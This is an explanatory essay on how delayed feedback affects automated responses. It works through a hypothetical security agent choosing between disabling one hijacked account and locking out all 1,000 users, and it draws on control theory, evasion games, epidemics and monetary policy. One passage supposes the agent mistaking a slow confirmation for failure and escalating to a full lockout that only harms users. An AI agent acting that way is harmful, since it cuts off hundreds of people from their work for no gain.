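# When slow feedback loops push automated systems toward indiscriminate fallback actions

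## What counts as a slow feedback loop and an indiscriminate fallback?

In a feedback loop, a system observes a situation, acts on it and observes the result. The loop is slow when observations arrive late compared with how fast the situation changes. The system may then lack current information about where a problem is or how far it has spread, and may replace a precise response with a wide one that also affects harmless things. The idea that slow feedback pushes automated systems toward such wide responses is a hypothesis, and testing it requires careful definitions of "slow" and "wide".

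A hypothetical company has 1,000 user accounts and a security agent, a program that watches logins and can act on its own. The agent detects that an intruder has taken over one employee's account. In one version of the example, the takeover happened a minute ago, and in the other, two hours ago. The agent can disable that account or lock out everyone.

Disabling the account is a targeted action, so it works only if the agent knows which account the intruder is using. The intruder is probably still in the original account after a minute, but after two hours may hold five others, and closing the original may not stop the intrusion. Locking out everyone is the fallback action, which the agent takes when it cannot rely on the targeted one. The lockout works whichever accounts the intruder holds, but it is indiscriminate because it also locks out hundreds of people at their desks. The work they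 lose is its collateral damage. The intruder is the hazard, a general name for whatever a system is trying to stop.

Microsoft's Defender security software can already take the narrow action in this example. According to its documentation, it automatically suspends compromised accounts, using detectors that Microsoft holds to a precision of 99% or higher. That figure measures how often an alarm about an account is correct. An agent could be 99% sure that an intruder took over one account and still have little idea how many others the intruder has taken since.

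### Feedback and the decision cycle

Engineers have studied feedback longest in automatic control. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the companion site to a control textbook by Karl Åström and Richard Murray, describes the basic loop as sensing, computation and actuation, and gives the thermostat and the car's cruise control as examples. Cruise control subtracts the car's measured speed from the speed the driver wants and adjusts the throttle according to this difference, called the error. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois contrast this with fixing the throttle in advance, which fails to hold the speed when the car meets a hill or takes on passengers. Feedback can also make a system unstable, and late measurements add to that risk, so delay limits a controller's gain (how strongly it reacts to an error of a given size). Ordinary control theory covers only part of the security agent's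 problem, because the agent must choose among 1,000 places to act, while cruise control only adjusts a single throttle.

The decision cycle is a looser description of the same loop, used for people and organisations as well as machines: observe, interpret, decide, act, and begin again. The best-known version, which has its critics, is US Air Force colonel John Boyd's "observe, orient, decide, act" loop. The decision cycle adds a step of interpretation to the control loop. A speedometer reading needs little interpretation, but a login from an unfamiliar city or the absence of any reply to a command needs a good deal. The cycle also shows that delay can affect an agent twice, since it hears late about the intruder and may hear equally late about what its own lockout did.

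### The parts of a response delay

Response delay is the time from an event until a response takes effect. It has four parts: sensing, detection, decision and execution. In the two-hour version of the example, an hour might pass before the login record reaches the agent (sensing) and another before the agent connects it with other records and recognises a theft (detection). If the agent then waits five minutes for a manager's approval (decision), and the company's servers take five more to start refusing the account (execution), the response delay is two hours and ten minutes.

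Plant disease control has the same parts on a longer timescale. *Optimising and Communicating Options for the Control of Invasive Plant Disease* (Cunniffe, Stutt and colleagues, 2015) models citrus canker, a bacterial disease that the United States tried to eradicate from Florida by felling trees. In the model's default settings, an infected tree takes 110 days on average to show symptoms. Inspectors come every 90 days and spot a symptomatic tree with probability 0.8, so the average wait for detection is about 68 days. The tree is felled 60 days after detection, to allow for legal notice periods and the time needed to bring in crews and equipment. The average time from infection to felling is therefore close to eight months, and the tree can infect others for all but about the first ten days.

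The slowest part of a feedback loop varies from case to case. In 2018 attackers stole access tokens from Facebook, the digital keys that keep a user logged in. Rosen (2018), in *An Update on the Security Issue*, reports that an unusual spike of activity began on 14 September, that the company determined on 25 September that it was an attack, and that within two days it had closed the vulnerability and reset the tokens. Most of the delay after the spike began went into working out what it meant, so a faster reset would have saved two days at most.

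### Observation age

How late a response comes is one matter, and how old the information behind it is another. Observation age is how long ago the state of the world that the system is acting on was true. Communications engineers call it "age of information". Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Age of Information*, define it at time t as

Δ(t) = t − u(t),

where u(t) is the time stamp of the freshest update received so far. Between updates the age grows by one second per second. When an update arrives, the age drops to however long that update spent in transit. Plotted over time it looks like the teeth of a saw.

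Age is therefore different from transmission delay. Suppose the agent receives a login report every 60 minutes and each report takes 2 minutes to arrive. The transmission delay is always 2 minutes, but the observation age climbs from 2 minutes to 62 and averages 32. Irregular reports raise the average age. If the gaps alternate between 10 and 110 minutes, the average gap is still 60 minutes, but the average age is about 53 minutes by Yates and colleagues' formula, because most moments fall inside a long gap. *Information Latency* (2026), which studies the economic cost of stale information, likewise argues that neither average latency nor average update frequency is enough to judge an information system. Sending reports as fast as possible doesn't solve the problem, because Yates and colleagues note that the reports can queue up in the network and arrive older than if the source had sent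 fewer.

Information can also be current when the system decides but out of date when the action takes effect. *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021) gives a small example of this execution delay. The world has two states and switches between them at each step with probability p, which is at least one half. The agent sees the current state perfectly, but each action takes effect m steps after the agent chooses it, and the agent earns a point whenever the action taking effect matches the state at that moment. The best fixed rule then earns a share (1 + (2p − 1)^m)/2 of what it would earn without delay. With p = 0.9, that is 90% at one step of delay, 76% at three and 55% at ten, which is close to guessing. With p = 1, the state switches at every step, so the agent can predict it exactly and no delay reduces its score.

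So an old observation does harm only to the extent that the world has changed in ways the system could not predict. *Information Latency* mentions a measure based on this idea, the "age of incorrect information", which is how long a belief has been wrong, regardless of when it formed. If the intruder has spent two hours in the same account reading mail, the agent's two-hour-old information is still correct and the targeted action would still work, but the agent cannot tell that this is the case.

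Delay makes the agent in the two-state world perform worse, but it doesn't make the agent's actions any broader, because both actions are equally narrow. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that, for constant delays, a longer delay lowers the best achievable performance, roughly because an agent with fresher information can always imitate one with staler information. The theorem doesn't cover how much an action affects, so the claim that delay changes this too needs separate evidence.

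### Slow compared with what?

Whether an hour's delay makes a feedback loop slow depends on how fast the hazard spreads. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself between database servers in January 2003, initially doubled its infections every 8.5 seconds and reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. Many sites were filtering its traffic within the hour, which the paper calls quick, but the filters did nothing to limit the spread because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. Code Red, a worm from 2001, doubled about every 37 minutes, so an hour's delay early in its spread would roughly triple the number of infected machines but still leave most of the network uninfected.

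Tree diseases spread so slowly that an hour makes little difference. In the citrus canker model from *Risk‐based management of invading plant disease* (Hyatt‐Twynam, Parnell and colleagues, 2017), which was fitted to an area north of Miami, the disease takes about 500 days to infect half of the trees. The *Update of the Scientific Opinion on the risks to plant health*, which covers the bacterium *Xylella fastidiosa* in the European Union, uses scenarios in which "early" detection comes three years after the bacterium arrives and "late" detection comes after four.

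The useful measure is therefore the response delay divided by the time the hazard needs to move or double. Intruders in company networks are slower than worms but faster than trees. Security Today's *AI Arms Race Accelerates as Cyber Breakout Times Drop to Seconds* (2026) reports an industry average of 29 minutes in 2025 between a break-in and the intruder's move to other systems. The one-minute alarm in the example would come before the average intruder moves, while the two-hour alarm would take about four times as long as the move. The fastest recorded intruder moved in 27 seconds, however, so even a one-minute alarm can come after the move.

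A feedback loop can become too slow even if its own speed doesn't change, because the hazard speeds up. Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to a second group that does the damage. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), an annual review of investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, puts the median time before that hand-off at more than 8 hours in 2022 and 22 seconds in 2025. The median intruder went unnoticed for 14 days, so an alarm after two hours would be a good result by current standards. When delays are very long, defenders can also lose the record of where the intruder went. Kutscher describes intrusions that lasted nearly 400 days in organisations that keep their logs for 90, which leaves the defender unable to reconstruct the intruder's path even if the intruder stopped moving long ago.

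### Action radius

Action radius is the number of places, people, machines or accounts that an action affects. Disabling the one account has a radius of 1, and the lockout has a radius of 1,000. Microsoft's preview feature "predictive shielding" falls in between. It also restricts accounts and devices that the attacker has not reached but probably will, because the attacker may have moved on by the time a defender notices a compromised device. Microsoft (2026) reports that the feature hardened 700 devices during a ransomware attack on an educational institution that had more than a couple of thousand.

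An action's radius is separate from its strength, how long it lasts, and whether anyone can undo it. Facebook's response to the token theft had a very wide radius. In *Security Update*, Rosen (2018) announced that the company had reset the tokens of almost 50 million accounts it believed were affected, and of another 40 million as a precaution. Two weeks later, the company said the attackers had stolen the tokens of about 30 million people. Some 60 million people had therefore been logged out unnecessarily, but they only had to log in again and did not need to change their passwords. By contrast, an agent that deletes a single compromised account, along with ten years of its owner's mail, takes an action with the smallest possible radius, but the loss is permanent if there is no backup.

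Some actions are both wide and permanent. Hyatt‐Twynam and colleagues describe the campaign against olive quick decline, the disease that *Xylella* causes in southern Italy, which required removing every host plant within 100 metres of a detected case. That meant removing hundreds of ancient olive trees for each diseased one found. Designers can also make an action gentler when they apply it more widely. When Microsoft's predictive shielding applies the "contain user" action to people who are merely at risk, it blocks only new sessions and leaves their existing ones running.

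An action with a large radius isn't necessarily indiscriminate either, because the collateral harm depends on what else lies within that radius. Filters against the Slammer worm blocked all traffic to one port (a numbered channel on a computer) at many sites. Hardly any legitimate traffic used that port, so nearly everything the filters stopped was the worm. Moore and colleagues argue that if the worm had used the ports that carry web pages or look up internet addresses, filtering those ports could have done more harm than the worm itself.

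### Three routes from delay to a wide action

If the agent in the example locks out all 1,000 accounts after a delay, the lockout could have any of three different causes, and it would look the same from outside in each case.

The agent may have made a reasoned choice with stale information. It knows that its picture is two hours old, judges that the intruder has probably moved, and concludes that the targeted action would miss. *Wait a Second! How Delays Disrupt Optimal Policies* (Dumnich and Wolfe, 2025) demonstrates this with a toy game. A shooter and a target stand in a row of three positions, and at every step the target stays put or moves left or right with equal probability. The shooter has a precise gun that kills outright but works only if both are in the same position, and an imprecise gun that does some damage at any distance. When the shooter sees the target in its own position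 without delay, the precise gun is the only optimal choice. When the sighting is one step old, the target is still there with probability one third, and the imprecise gun becomes the only optimal choice. If only some sightings arrive late, the precise gun remains the better choice until the chance of delay reaches 80%.

Dumnich and Wolfe then trained agents in a more complicated three-player simulation. The agent that learned without delay relied heavily on a precise special attack, which hurt its performance once messages began to arrive late. Its average disadvantage was 631 reward points when the attack needed near-perfect aim and 97 when the attack tolerated a miss of three steps. These results are good evidence that precision is less valuable when information is stale, but weaker evidence about indiscriminate action, because neither game contains a bystander. Choosing the forgiving gun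 only reduces the shooter's power, whereas the lockout affects 1,000 users.

The same lockout can result from a timeout, a preset waiting time after which a system acts without the information or approval it was waiting for. The company might have configured the agent to ask a human analyst what to do and to lock every account if no answer comes within 15 minutes. If the analyst is at lunch, everyone loses access, even when the intruder has not moved and the agent has data showing this. The agent makes no judgment at the time, because a person already chose the wide action, perhaps years earlier. Configuration files, design rules and incident reports can establish that the timer fired and what it triggered, though the firing alone does not show whether the rule was wise.

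The third possibility is a misjudgment, in which a person or an agent mistakes a lack of feedback for failure. Suppose the agent successfully disables the compromised account, but the confirmation is slow to arrive. The agent concludes that the intruder has blocked the command and escalates to the full lockout, which adds only collateral harm. A proof about optimal choices cannot show how often this happens, because the behaviour is a mistake. Finding out requires experiments in which researchers delay the feedback and watch what people or agents do, or logs detailed enough to show what the agent knew when it escalated.

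## Why does an older observation require a wider action?

An observation of a moving object records where it was. Without a newer report, the object could now be anywhere it has had time to reach, and the range of possible positions usually grows as the observation ages. An action that must succeed wherever the object has gone has to cover that whole range. Since the 1950s, mathematicians have studied this reason for deliberately choosing a wide action, mostly through games about bombers, ships and submarines.

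### Two guns and three positions

In Dumnich and Wolfe's shooting game, which is small enough to solve by hand, an old sighting makes the imprecise gun the better choice. The shooter and the target both start in the middle of three positions. The imprecise gun removes three quarters of the target's health if the target is in the shooter's position, half if it is one position away, and a quarter if it is two away. A kill earns one point, and each step before the kill reduces the point's value by a tenth.

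With a current sighting, the precise gun kills at once and earns the full point. The imprecise gun earns 0.9 because each shot from the middle removes at least half of the target's health but never all of it, so a kill takes exactly two shots.

If the sighting is one step old, the imprecise gun still earns 0.9 points, because it kills in two shots wherever the target goes. The precise gun earns the full point only if the target has stayed in the middle, which happens a third of the time. After a miss, the shooter can switch to the imprecise gun and kill the target two steps late, for 0.81 points. Starting with the precise gun therefore earns an average of 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.81 = 0.87 points, slightly less than 0.9.

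The same arithmetic explains the 80% crossover that Dumnich and Wolfe found when only some sightings arrive late. If a sighting is late with probability q, the precise gun misses with probability 2q/3, and a miss lowers the score by 0.19. The precise gun's expected score is therefore 1 − 0.127q, which drops below the wide weapon's 0.9 once q passes 0.79. The wide weapon becomes the better choice only because it is nearly as good as the precise gun. If the wide weapon needed three shots instead of two, it would score 0.81, and the precise gun would remain the better first choice at 0.82 even if every sighting arrived late.

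For their more complicated three-player simulation, Dumnich and Wolfe trained an agent by trial and error, using a standard method called Q-learning. They trained separate versions at mean message delays of 0, 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 milliseconds and tested every version at every delay. The version trained without delay did best only when there was no delay. The version trained at 200 milliseconds did best at mean delays from 100 to 800. It beat the versions trained at 400 and 800 even at those delays, perhaps because long delays make it harder to learn from experience.

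Dumnich and Wolfe set the width of the special attack themselves. The fall in the penalty from 631 points to 97 therefore measures how much a wider attack protects an agent that ignores delay, but it is not evidence that agents learn to choose a wider attack.

A row of three positions is too small to show what happens at longer delays, because the target can already be anywhere in it after one step.

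### The bomber and the battleship

*The Problem of Aiming and Evasion*, written by the mathematician Rufus Isaacs at the RAND Corporation, describes such a world. A battleship's captain knows that an enemy bomber is overhead but can't see it. The bomber carries one bomb and the pilot's aim is perfect, but the bomb takes time to fall, so the pilot has to aim at where the ship will be. The pilot can watch the ship for as long as necessary before dropping it. The captain learns when and where the bomb fell only when it explodes.

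Isaacs measured the lag from the last sighting of the ship to the explosion, so the lag is the age of the observation when the action takes effect. To make the problem manageable, he replaced the ocean with an endless row of points. The ship must move one point left or right at each unit of time.

With a lag of one move, the ship can be at either of two points. The captain's best plan is to toss a coin for every move, and the pilot hits half the time.

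With a lag of two moves, the ship can end up two points to the left, two points to the right, or back where it was. The captain wants to make all three equally likely, so that the pilot hits only one third of the time. The captain can do this once, by tossing a coin for the first move and then continuing in the same direction with probability 2/3. But the pilot may wait for one move before dropping the bomb. Suppose the first move is to the left. To make the three positions equally likely from there as well, the captain must always make the third move to the right if the second was to the right. A pilot who has seen the ship go left and then right therefore knows its next move. Only the move after that is uncertain, so the pilot can then hit at least half the time.

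Isaacs looked for a compromise that the captain could keep up indefinitely, and let the ship turn with the same probability x at every move. Two moves later, the ship is

- two points further on with probability (1 − x)², if it continues twice;
- back where it was with probability x, since this happens exactly when the second move reverses the first;
- two points behind with probability x(1 − x), if it turns and then continues.

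The pilot aims at the likeliest point. The third probability is never larger than the second, so the captain need only keep the first two down. Turning more often lowers the first and raises the second, and the best choice is where they meet:

x = (1 − x)², which gives x = (3 − √5)/2 ≈ 0.382.

The captain should turn 38.2% of the time, and the pilot then hits with probability 0.382. It was harder to prove that the pilot can do this well however the captain steers, which Dubins did in 1953 and Isaacs and Karlin did independently. Ferguson, in *On Discrete Evasion Games with a Two-Move Information Lag*, added a proof that gives the pilot explicit instructions for getting as close to 0.382 as desired, though never quite reaching it. Washburn (1971) explains in *An Introduction to Evasion Games* that this is because the pilot always gains by waiting a little longer before firing, but not by waiting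 forever.

The game with a lag of three moves appears not to have been fully solved. Ferguson placed the hit probability between 0.284 and 0.294. To hold the pilot to the upper figure, the captain continues straight with probability 0.634 if the last move was straight and 0.732 if it was a turn. Goodson (1983), in *Near-optimal Finite Solutions to the Three and Four Step Discrete Evasion Games*, cites tighter bounds of 0.2842 and 0.2890, which Joseph Bram obtained in 1973. Bram's captain keeps track of how many moves have passed since the last turn, with no limit on the count. Morozov (2017), in *On solution of some multistage game with a lag*, proposed a method for a truncated version in which the pilot must attack by a set time.

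Goodson found a plan for four moves that limits the pilot to 0.237. Goodson also notes that a captain who knew the moment of attack could make every reachable point equally likely, which gives the third column of the table.

| Lag in moves | Points where the ship could be | Hit probability if the captain knows when the attack comes | Hit probability if the captain does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
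| 1 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.333 | 0.382 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.250 | 0.284 to 0.289 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.200 | at most 0.237 |

A pilot with one bomb therefore does worse as the lag grows, but can compensate by dropping more bombs. To be certain of a hit, the pilot needs one bomb for each point where the battleship could be, which means two bombs at a lag of one move, three at a lag of two, and so on. For at least an even chance, the pilot needs only one bomb at a lag of one move, but two at a lag of two. Washburn works out that the captain's best fixed rule against two bombs is to turn half the time, which limits the pilot's chance of a hit to 0.75. The extra bombs cause no collateral damage because the sea around the battleship is empty.

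The number of points where the ship could be grows slowly here because the ship has only two choices at each move. Ferguson extended the two-move game to networks in which every point has the same number of neighbours and no four points form a closed loop. On a honeycomb, where each point has three neighbours, the ship can be at any of seven points after two moves, and the pilot's chance falls to 0.172. With ten neighbours per point, the ship can be at any of 91 points, and Ferguson's formula gives a chance of 0.012. Each further move multiplies the number of possible points by about nine, as long as the paths don't rejoin. An intruder who can reach many other accounts from each account is more like a ship on this network than a ship on a line. Even a short delay can then leave a defender with a very long list of accounts to check, only one of which contains the intruder.

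### From points to areas

On the open sea, the set of possible positions is an area, and Washburn derives how large the attack must be to match it. Let the ship have top speed V, let the time between the last sighting and the impact be T, and let the bomb destroy everything within an area S, whose shape the pilot can choose. The ship can't travel further than VT, so it must be inside a circle of that radius around the point of the last sighting. The area of the circle is πV²T². Whatever the captain does, the pilot can guarantee a hit probability of at least

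P = S/(πV²T²).

One way to achieve this is to make the lethal area a wedge of the circle and point it in a random direction. Every place in the circle then has the same chance of falling inside the wedge, equal to the wedge's share of the circle.

Solving for the area gives S = PπV²T². For a fixed guarantee P, the lethal area S must grow with the square of the delay T, so doubling the delay quadruples the required area.

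The pilot can usually do better than this guarantee. To limit the pilot to it, the captain would have to make every place in the circle equally likely at the moment of impact. A captain who knew when the bomb was on its way could do this by choosing a random place in the circle and sailing there. Without that knowledge, the captain would have to achieve the same even odds at the end of every period of length T.

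Washburn explains why this fails with a simpler case, a missile fired at a train on a straight track. Suppose the missile destroys half the length of track that the train could reach during the delay, so the formula guarantees a hit probability of one half. The driver might choose a velocity at random, keep it for a time T, and then choose again. If the attacker fires halfway through one of these periods, the train's movement during the delay combines two random velocities, and moderate totals are likelier than extreme ones. Aiming at the stretch around the train's present position then hits three times out of four. An attacker who fires just after the driver chooses a new velocity can do even better, because the train will keep that velocity for nearly the whole delay. Simple extrapolation then gives a certain hit, even with a very small warhead.

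Changing velocity more often makes the train harder to extrapolate but also keeps it closer to where it was, because the random changes cancel out. With N independent choices during the delay, the variance of the train's displacement is only 1/N of what a single choice would give, so an attacker need only aim at the train's last observed position. Washburn's best compromise is to run at full speed and reverse at random moments, about 2.3 times per delay on average, which holds the attacker to a hit probability of about two thirds. If both sides play optimally, the hit probability lies between that and the one half the attacker can guarantee. The known bounds are also far apart in two dimensions.

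So the formula overstates the area needed by an attacker who can keep watching and pick the moment to fire, but it correctly predicts how fast that area grows. The game depends only on V, T and S, and doubling T doubles every distance the ship can cover. This gives the same game on a map at twice the scale, so the pilot needs exactly four times the area for the same chance of a hit.

Washburn also describes a related game, solved by Bram, that limits the target's typical speed instead of its top speed. The best possible prediction in that game is typically off by 2/π, or about 64%, of the distance the target covers at its typical speed during the delay. A long record of the target's movements removes about a third of the error, but the rest still grows in proportion to the delay.

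A larger set of possible positions doesn't always lead to a wider action, because some systems, such as interceptor missiles, can't strike a whole region. An interceptor's guidance relies on an estimate of how far it will miss if neither side manoeuvres again. In *Comprehensive Approach to Directly Addressing Estimation Delays in Stochastic Guidance* (2026), delayed information turns this single number into a set of possible values, and the missile steers by the centre of the set, so its action stays as narrow as before but the possible error is larger. Games with several players are less well understood. *Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Differential Games with Defender-Side Information Delay* (2026) studies defenders who know only where their attackers used to be, and notes that no earlier work had found optimal strategies for that game.

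### Hazards that travel, diffuse and multiply

The square law applies to a hazard that can keep travelling in one direction at full speed. *The Diesel Submarine Flaming Datum Problem* (Hohzaki and Washburn, 2001) analyses a submarine that has just torpedoed a ship. The burning ship marks where the submarine was, and the submarine's crew knows this. Unlike the bomber's pilot, the searchers have a single sighting that keeps getting older, and no later movements to extrapolate from. The crew, unlike the battleship's captain, can therefore make the submarine equally likely to be anywhere in the growing circle at every moment. It does this by choosing one random course and one random speed, with higher speeds more likely.

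At 15 knots, that circle covers 177 square nautical miles after half an hour and 707 after an hour. In Hohzaki and Washburn's example, the searchers can cover 200 square nautical miles an hour and must leave three hours after the attack. If they arrive after half an hour, they can expect 0.47 detections, which gives them about a 38% chance of finding the submarine at least once. If they arrive after an hour, they can expect 0.19, or about a 17% chance. Because their search rate is fixed, they can't widen the search to match the circle, so the delay lowers their chance of success.

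Knowing the hazard's limits can partly make up for an old sighting. If the submarine's battery is only a quarter full, the submarine can't sustain 15 knots. Searchers who know this can concentrate on a smaller circle, which raises the expected number of detections after a half-hour delay to between 0.67 and 0.82.

A hazard that diffuses keeps changing direction at random, so its movements largely cancel out, as they do for Washburn's restless train driver, and it usually stays close to where it started. Suppose a sick animal wanders at 100 metres a minute and picks a new random direction every minute. After an hour it could be up to 6 kilometres away, anywhere in a circle of 113 square kilometres, but a circle of 4.3 square kilometres contains it with a probability of 90%. After two hours, the circle it could reach has quadrupled to 452 square kilometres, while the 90% circle has only doubled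 to 8.7. Most of the reduction in area comes from accepting a 10% chance of missing the animal. Certainty still requires covering everywhere it could have reached, and that area grows with the square of the delay, as it does for the submarine.

A hazard that multiplies grows faster still. Suppose the intruder in the company with 1,000 accounts keeps every account already taken, and the number doubles every half hour. The intruder holds 4 accounts after one hour, 16 after two and 256 after four, and would hold all 1,000 after five. Each time the delay doubles, the number of accounts is squared. Real outbreaks slow down as they run out of new victims, so this is a fair description of only the early stages.

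Multiplication also changes how many harmless accounts a wide action affects. If a single intruder moves from account to account and leaves each one behind, a lockout of all 1,000 affects 999 harmless accounts, however late it comes. With better information, a defender could close just one. If the intruder multiplies, even a defender with perfect information must close 16 accounts after two hours and 256 after four. A full lockout would affect 984 harmless accounts after two hours, 744 after four and none by the fifth hour.

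## When does delay favour a wider action, a weaker one, or none?

A wide action can make up for an old observation, but it may do more harm than the problem it solves. Late information is also a well-established reason to do less. Control engineers have known for about a century that delayed feedback can make a controller unstable unless it reacts gently, and economists have a related result that favours weaker action when its effects are uncertain. Both results concern how strong an action should be, which is a separate question from how wide it should be.

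### Delay limits gain

Suppose a valve mixes hot and cold water, which then takes two minutes to flow through a long pipe to a thermometer. Let x be the number of degrees by which the water leaving the valve is too cold. A controller turns the valve at a speed proportional to the latest thermometer reading, so

x′(t) = −k x(t − τ),

where x′(t) is the rate at which the error changes, τ is the delay and k is the gain. With k = 1 per minute, a reading of 10 degrees too cold makes the controller warm the water by 10 degrees a minute.

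Without a delay, any positive gain would remove the error, and a higher gain would remove it faster. With the two-minute delay, a gain of 1 produces growing temperature swings. Suppose the water has been 10 degrees too cold for some time when someone switches the controller on. The water leaving the valve reaches the right temperature after one minute, but the thermometer still shows 10 degrees too cold for another minute, then takes a third minute to reach the right temperature. By then the water leaving the valve is 15 degrees too hot. The next swing takes it to 21 degrees too cold.

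*Stability conditions for scalar delay differential equations with a nondelay term* (2016) shows that the error in this equation dies out only if kτ is below π/2, or about 1.57. At exactly π/2, the temperature swings forever in cycles four times as long as the delay, so each reading is a quarter of a cycle old. When the water passes through the right temperature, the controller is still reacting to the last extreme, so it drives the water equally far to the other side.

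A loop below this limit may still overshoot many times before it settles. *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (Haskovec, 2020) gives kτ ≤ 1/e, or about 0.368, as the condition for avoiding oscillation altogether. One way to see why is to try a solution that shrinks at a steady rate r. It satisfies the equation only if k = r e^(−rτ), and the right-hand side never exceeds 1/(eτ), so no such solution exists when kτ is above 1/e.

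With a two-minute delay, the gain must stay below 0.785 per minute for stability, and at or below 0.184 per minute to avoid oscillation. At 0.184, the controller reduces a 10-degree error to one degree in about seven minutes without overshooting. Doubling the delay halves both limits.

Some controllers react to a mixture of newer and older readings. Bernard and Crauste (2014) prove in *Optimal linear stability condition for scalar differential equations with distributed delay* that such a loop is stable whenever a loop with a fixed delay of the same average length is stable, so a gain below 0.785 still keeps the loop stable. However, the limit for avoiding oscillation can become stricter. If the weight of a reading falls off exponentially with its age, a condition that Haskovec cites gives a limit of 0.125 per minute for an average age of two minutes.

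Reducing the gain doesn't always help. The water in the example keeps whatever temperature the valve gives it, but in a chemical reactor that produces its own heat, an error can grow unaided. If it grows at a rate a, the equation becomes

x′(t) = a x(t) − k x(t − τ).

The gain k now has a lower limit as well, because it must exceed the growth rate a for the corrections to outpace the growth. As the delay increases, the upper limit falls towards the lower one, and the two meet when aτ = 1. With a two-minute delay, they meet when the error doubles every 83 seconds. If the error grows any faster, every gain is either too weak or too strong.

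These limits on gain can't show how delay affects action radius, because the water controller, like cruise control, has only one place to act. The security agent could act gently but widely, for example by asking all 1,000 users for a second password. The limits therefore don't refute the hypothesis that delay favours wider actions, but they do rule out a cruder version, that a controller should react harder to make up for late feedback.

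### Predicting the present

In 1957 the engineer Otto Smith published a method for removing the limit on gain. The controller runs a model of the process and uses it to calculate what the delayed sensor can't yet show. In the water example, the controller has a record of every turn of the valve in the past two minutes, so it can work out the temperature of the water leaving the valve now. Wafi (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation*, gives the signal to which the controller reacts as

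y_f = y − y_n + y_0,

where y is the sensor reading, y_n is the reading that the model predicts for the same moment, and y_0 is the model's estimate without the delay. Suppose the thermometer shows 10 degrees too cold, exactly as the model predicted, and the model's estimate for the water now leaving the valve is 2 degrees too cold. The controller then reacts to an error of 2 degrees instead of 10. If the thermometer shows 11, one more than predicted, the controller reacts to an error of 3.

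When the model is perfect, y and y_n cancel, and the delay disappears from the feedback loop. The delay then places no limit on the gain, although the corrected water still takes two minutes to come out of the pipe. When the model is wrong, some of the delayed feedback remains. For processes that settle by themselves, Wafi proves a condition under which the loop stays stable even if the delay in the model is wrong. In the simplest case, the gain multiplied by the error in the delay must be less than 1. The error must therefore be under a minute for a gain of 1 per minute, and under six seconds for a gain of 10 per minute.

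Prediction is much harder when the process is unstable. If errors double every minute, a controller that is slightly wrong about the state two minutes ago is four times as wrong about the present. In general, if errors grow exponentially at rate a, forecasting across a delay τ multiplies the initial error by e^(aτ).

Smith's original design has a worse problem, because its model runs alongside the process indefinitely and both receive the same commands, so no command can close a gap between them. If errors double every minute, a gap of a hundredth of a degree grows to about 10 degrees in ten minutes. *Optimal Estimation with Sensor Delay* (Cao, Cowan and Freudenberg, 2022) shows that the design cannot stabilise an unstable process, except for processes that hold their last setting, like the mixing valve. *Modified Smith predictor for unstable linear systems* (2025) adds that Smith's design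 requires the engineer to know the process's parameters.

Wafi got good results from a Smith predictor in simulations of an unstable process, but the stability proof excludes such processes, so Wafi treats these runs of limited length as evidence about the tested cases only. Cao and colleagues analyse a sounder approach, which uses each new measurement to correct the estimate of the state itself. They suggest that the human brain may do something similar. Visual feedback reaches our movements 110 to 160 milliseconds late. A Smith predictor could explain how people reach for objects despite this delay, but not how they keep their balance, because a standing body is unstable.

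Better prediction reduces the need for a weaker or a wider action if the hazard behaves predictably. An intruder who deliberately moves at random, like Isaacs's battleship captain, is much harder to predict.

### Brainard's case for a smaller action

In 1967 the economist William Brainard considered a policymaker who doesn't know exactly how well a policy will work. Barlevy, in *Policymaking under uncertainty*, sets out the result. With the symbols changed slightly, the policymaker wants to bring a quantity y to zero, where

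y = x − (b + ε)r + u.

Here x is the known problem, r is the size of the action, and b is the average effect of one unit of action. The actual effect differs from b by a random amount ε with variance σ², and u stands for all other disturbances. If the policymaker wants to make the average of y² as small as possible, the best action is

r = x / (b + σ²/b).

Suppose a central bank wants to lower inflation by 2 percentage points, and raising its interest rate by one point lowers inflation by one point on average. If the bank were sure of this effect, it would raise the rate by 2 points. If the effect has a standard deviation of 0.5, the formula gives a rise of 2/1.25 = 1.6 points. This leaves inflation 0.4 points too high on average, but a larger rise would make the outcome more variable. Ignoring other disturbances, the average squared miss is 1.0 for the full rise and 0.8 for the smaller one.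 The Banque de France illustrates the principle with a comparison by Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, to a doctor who is unsure of a medicine's potency and starts with "a somewhat smaller dose".

The variance of u doesn't appear in the formula, so in this model uncertainty about the size of the problem isn't a reason for a smaller action, as long as the policymaker's estimate is unbiased. Delay makes the estimate less accurate because the observation is old, but it is a reason for caution in Brainard's sense only if it also makes the effect of the action uncertain.

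Delay does create that kind of uncertainty for a targeted action, because the action may miss. But if the action either works fully, with probability q, or has no effect, Brainard's formula gives r = x/b, the same action as under certainty. The average effect is qb and its variance is q(1 − q)b², so q cancels out. A miss leaves the problem unchanged whatever the size of the action, so the policymaker may as well choose the size that is right for a hit. Brainard's result therefore gives no reason to act more weakly when the system may act in the wrong place, which is the case that matters most for the hypothesis. Any such reason has to come from the drawbacks of the action itself, which Brainard's model leaves out.

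### Guarding against the worst case

Brainard's policymaker can assign probabilities to the possible effects. Robust control, which economists borrowed from engineering, is a method for cases where nobody can assign them. The policymaker picks the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

Early applications to monetary policy found that guarding against the worst case called for stronger action. Barlevy explains one reason using a model where the central bank must respond to last period's shock before it can observe the present one. A fraction ρ of each shock carries over into the next period. If the bank knew that ρ was 0.7, it would offset 70% of last period's shock. If it knew only that ρ was between 0.5 and 0.9, it would offset 77% to guard against the worst case. A shock that fades slowly does more damage in total, so reacting too weakly to a persistent shock does more harm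 than reacting too strongly to a brief one.

This asymmetry matters more here than the focus on worst cases. A bank that considered 0.5 and 0.9 equally likely and minimised its average loss would offset even more, 82%. In Brainard's own setting, robust control can lead to doing nothing. If the policy's effect could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.9, the robust choice is the full 2-point rise in the interest rate. If it could be anywhere from −0.1 to 2.1, the rise might make inflation slightly worse, and the robust choice is no rise at all. Barlevy regards such a jump as a weakness of the method, because a tiny improvement in the worst case can mean much worse results in most others.

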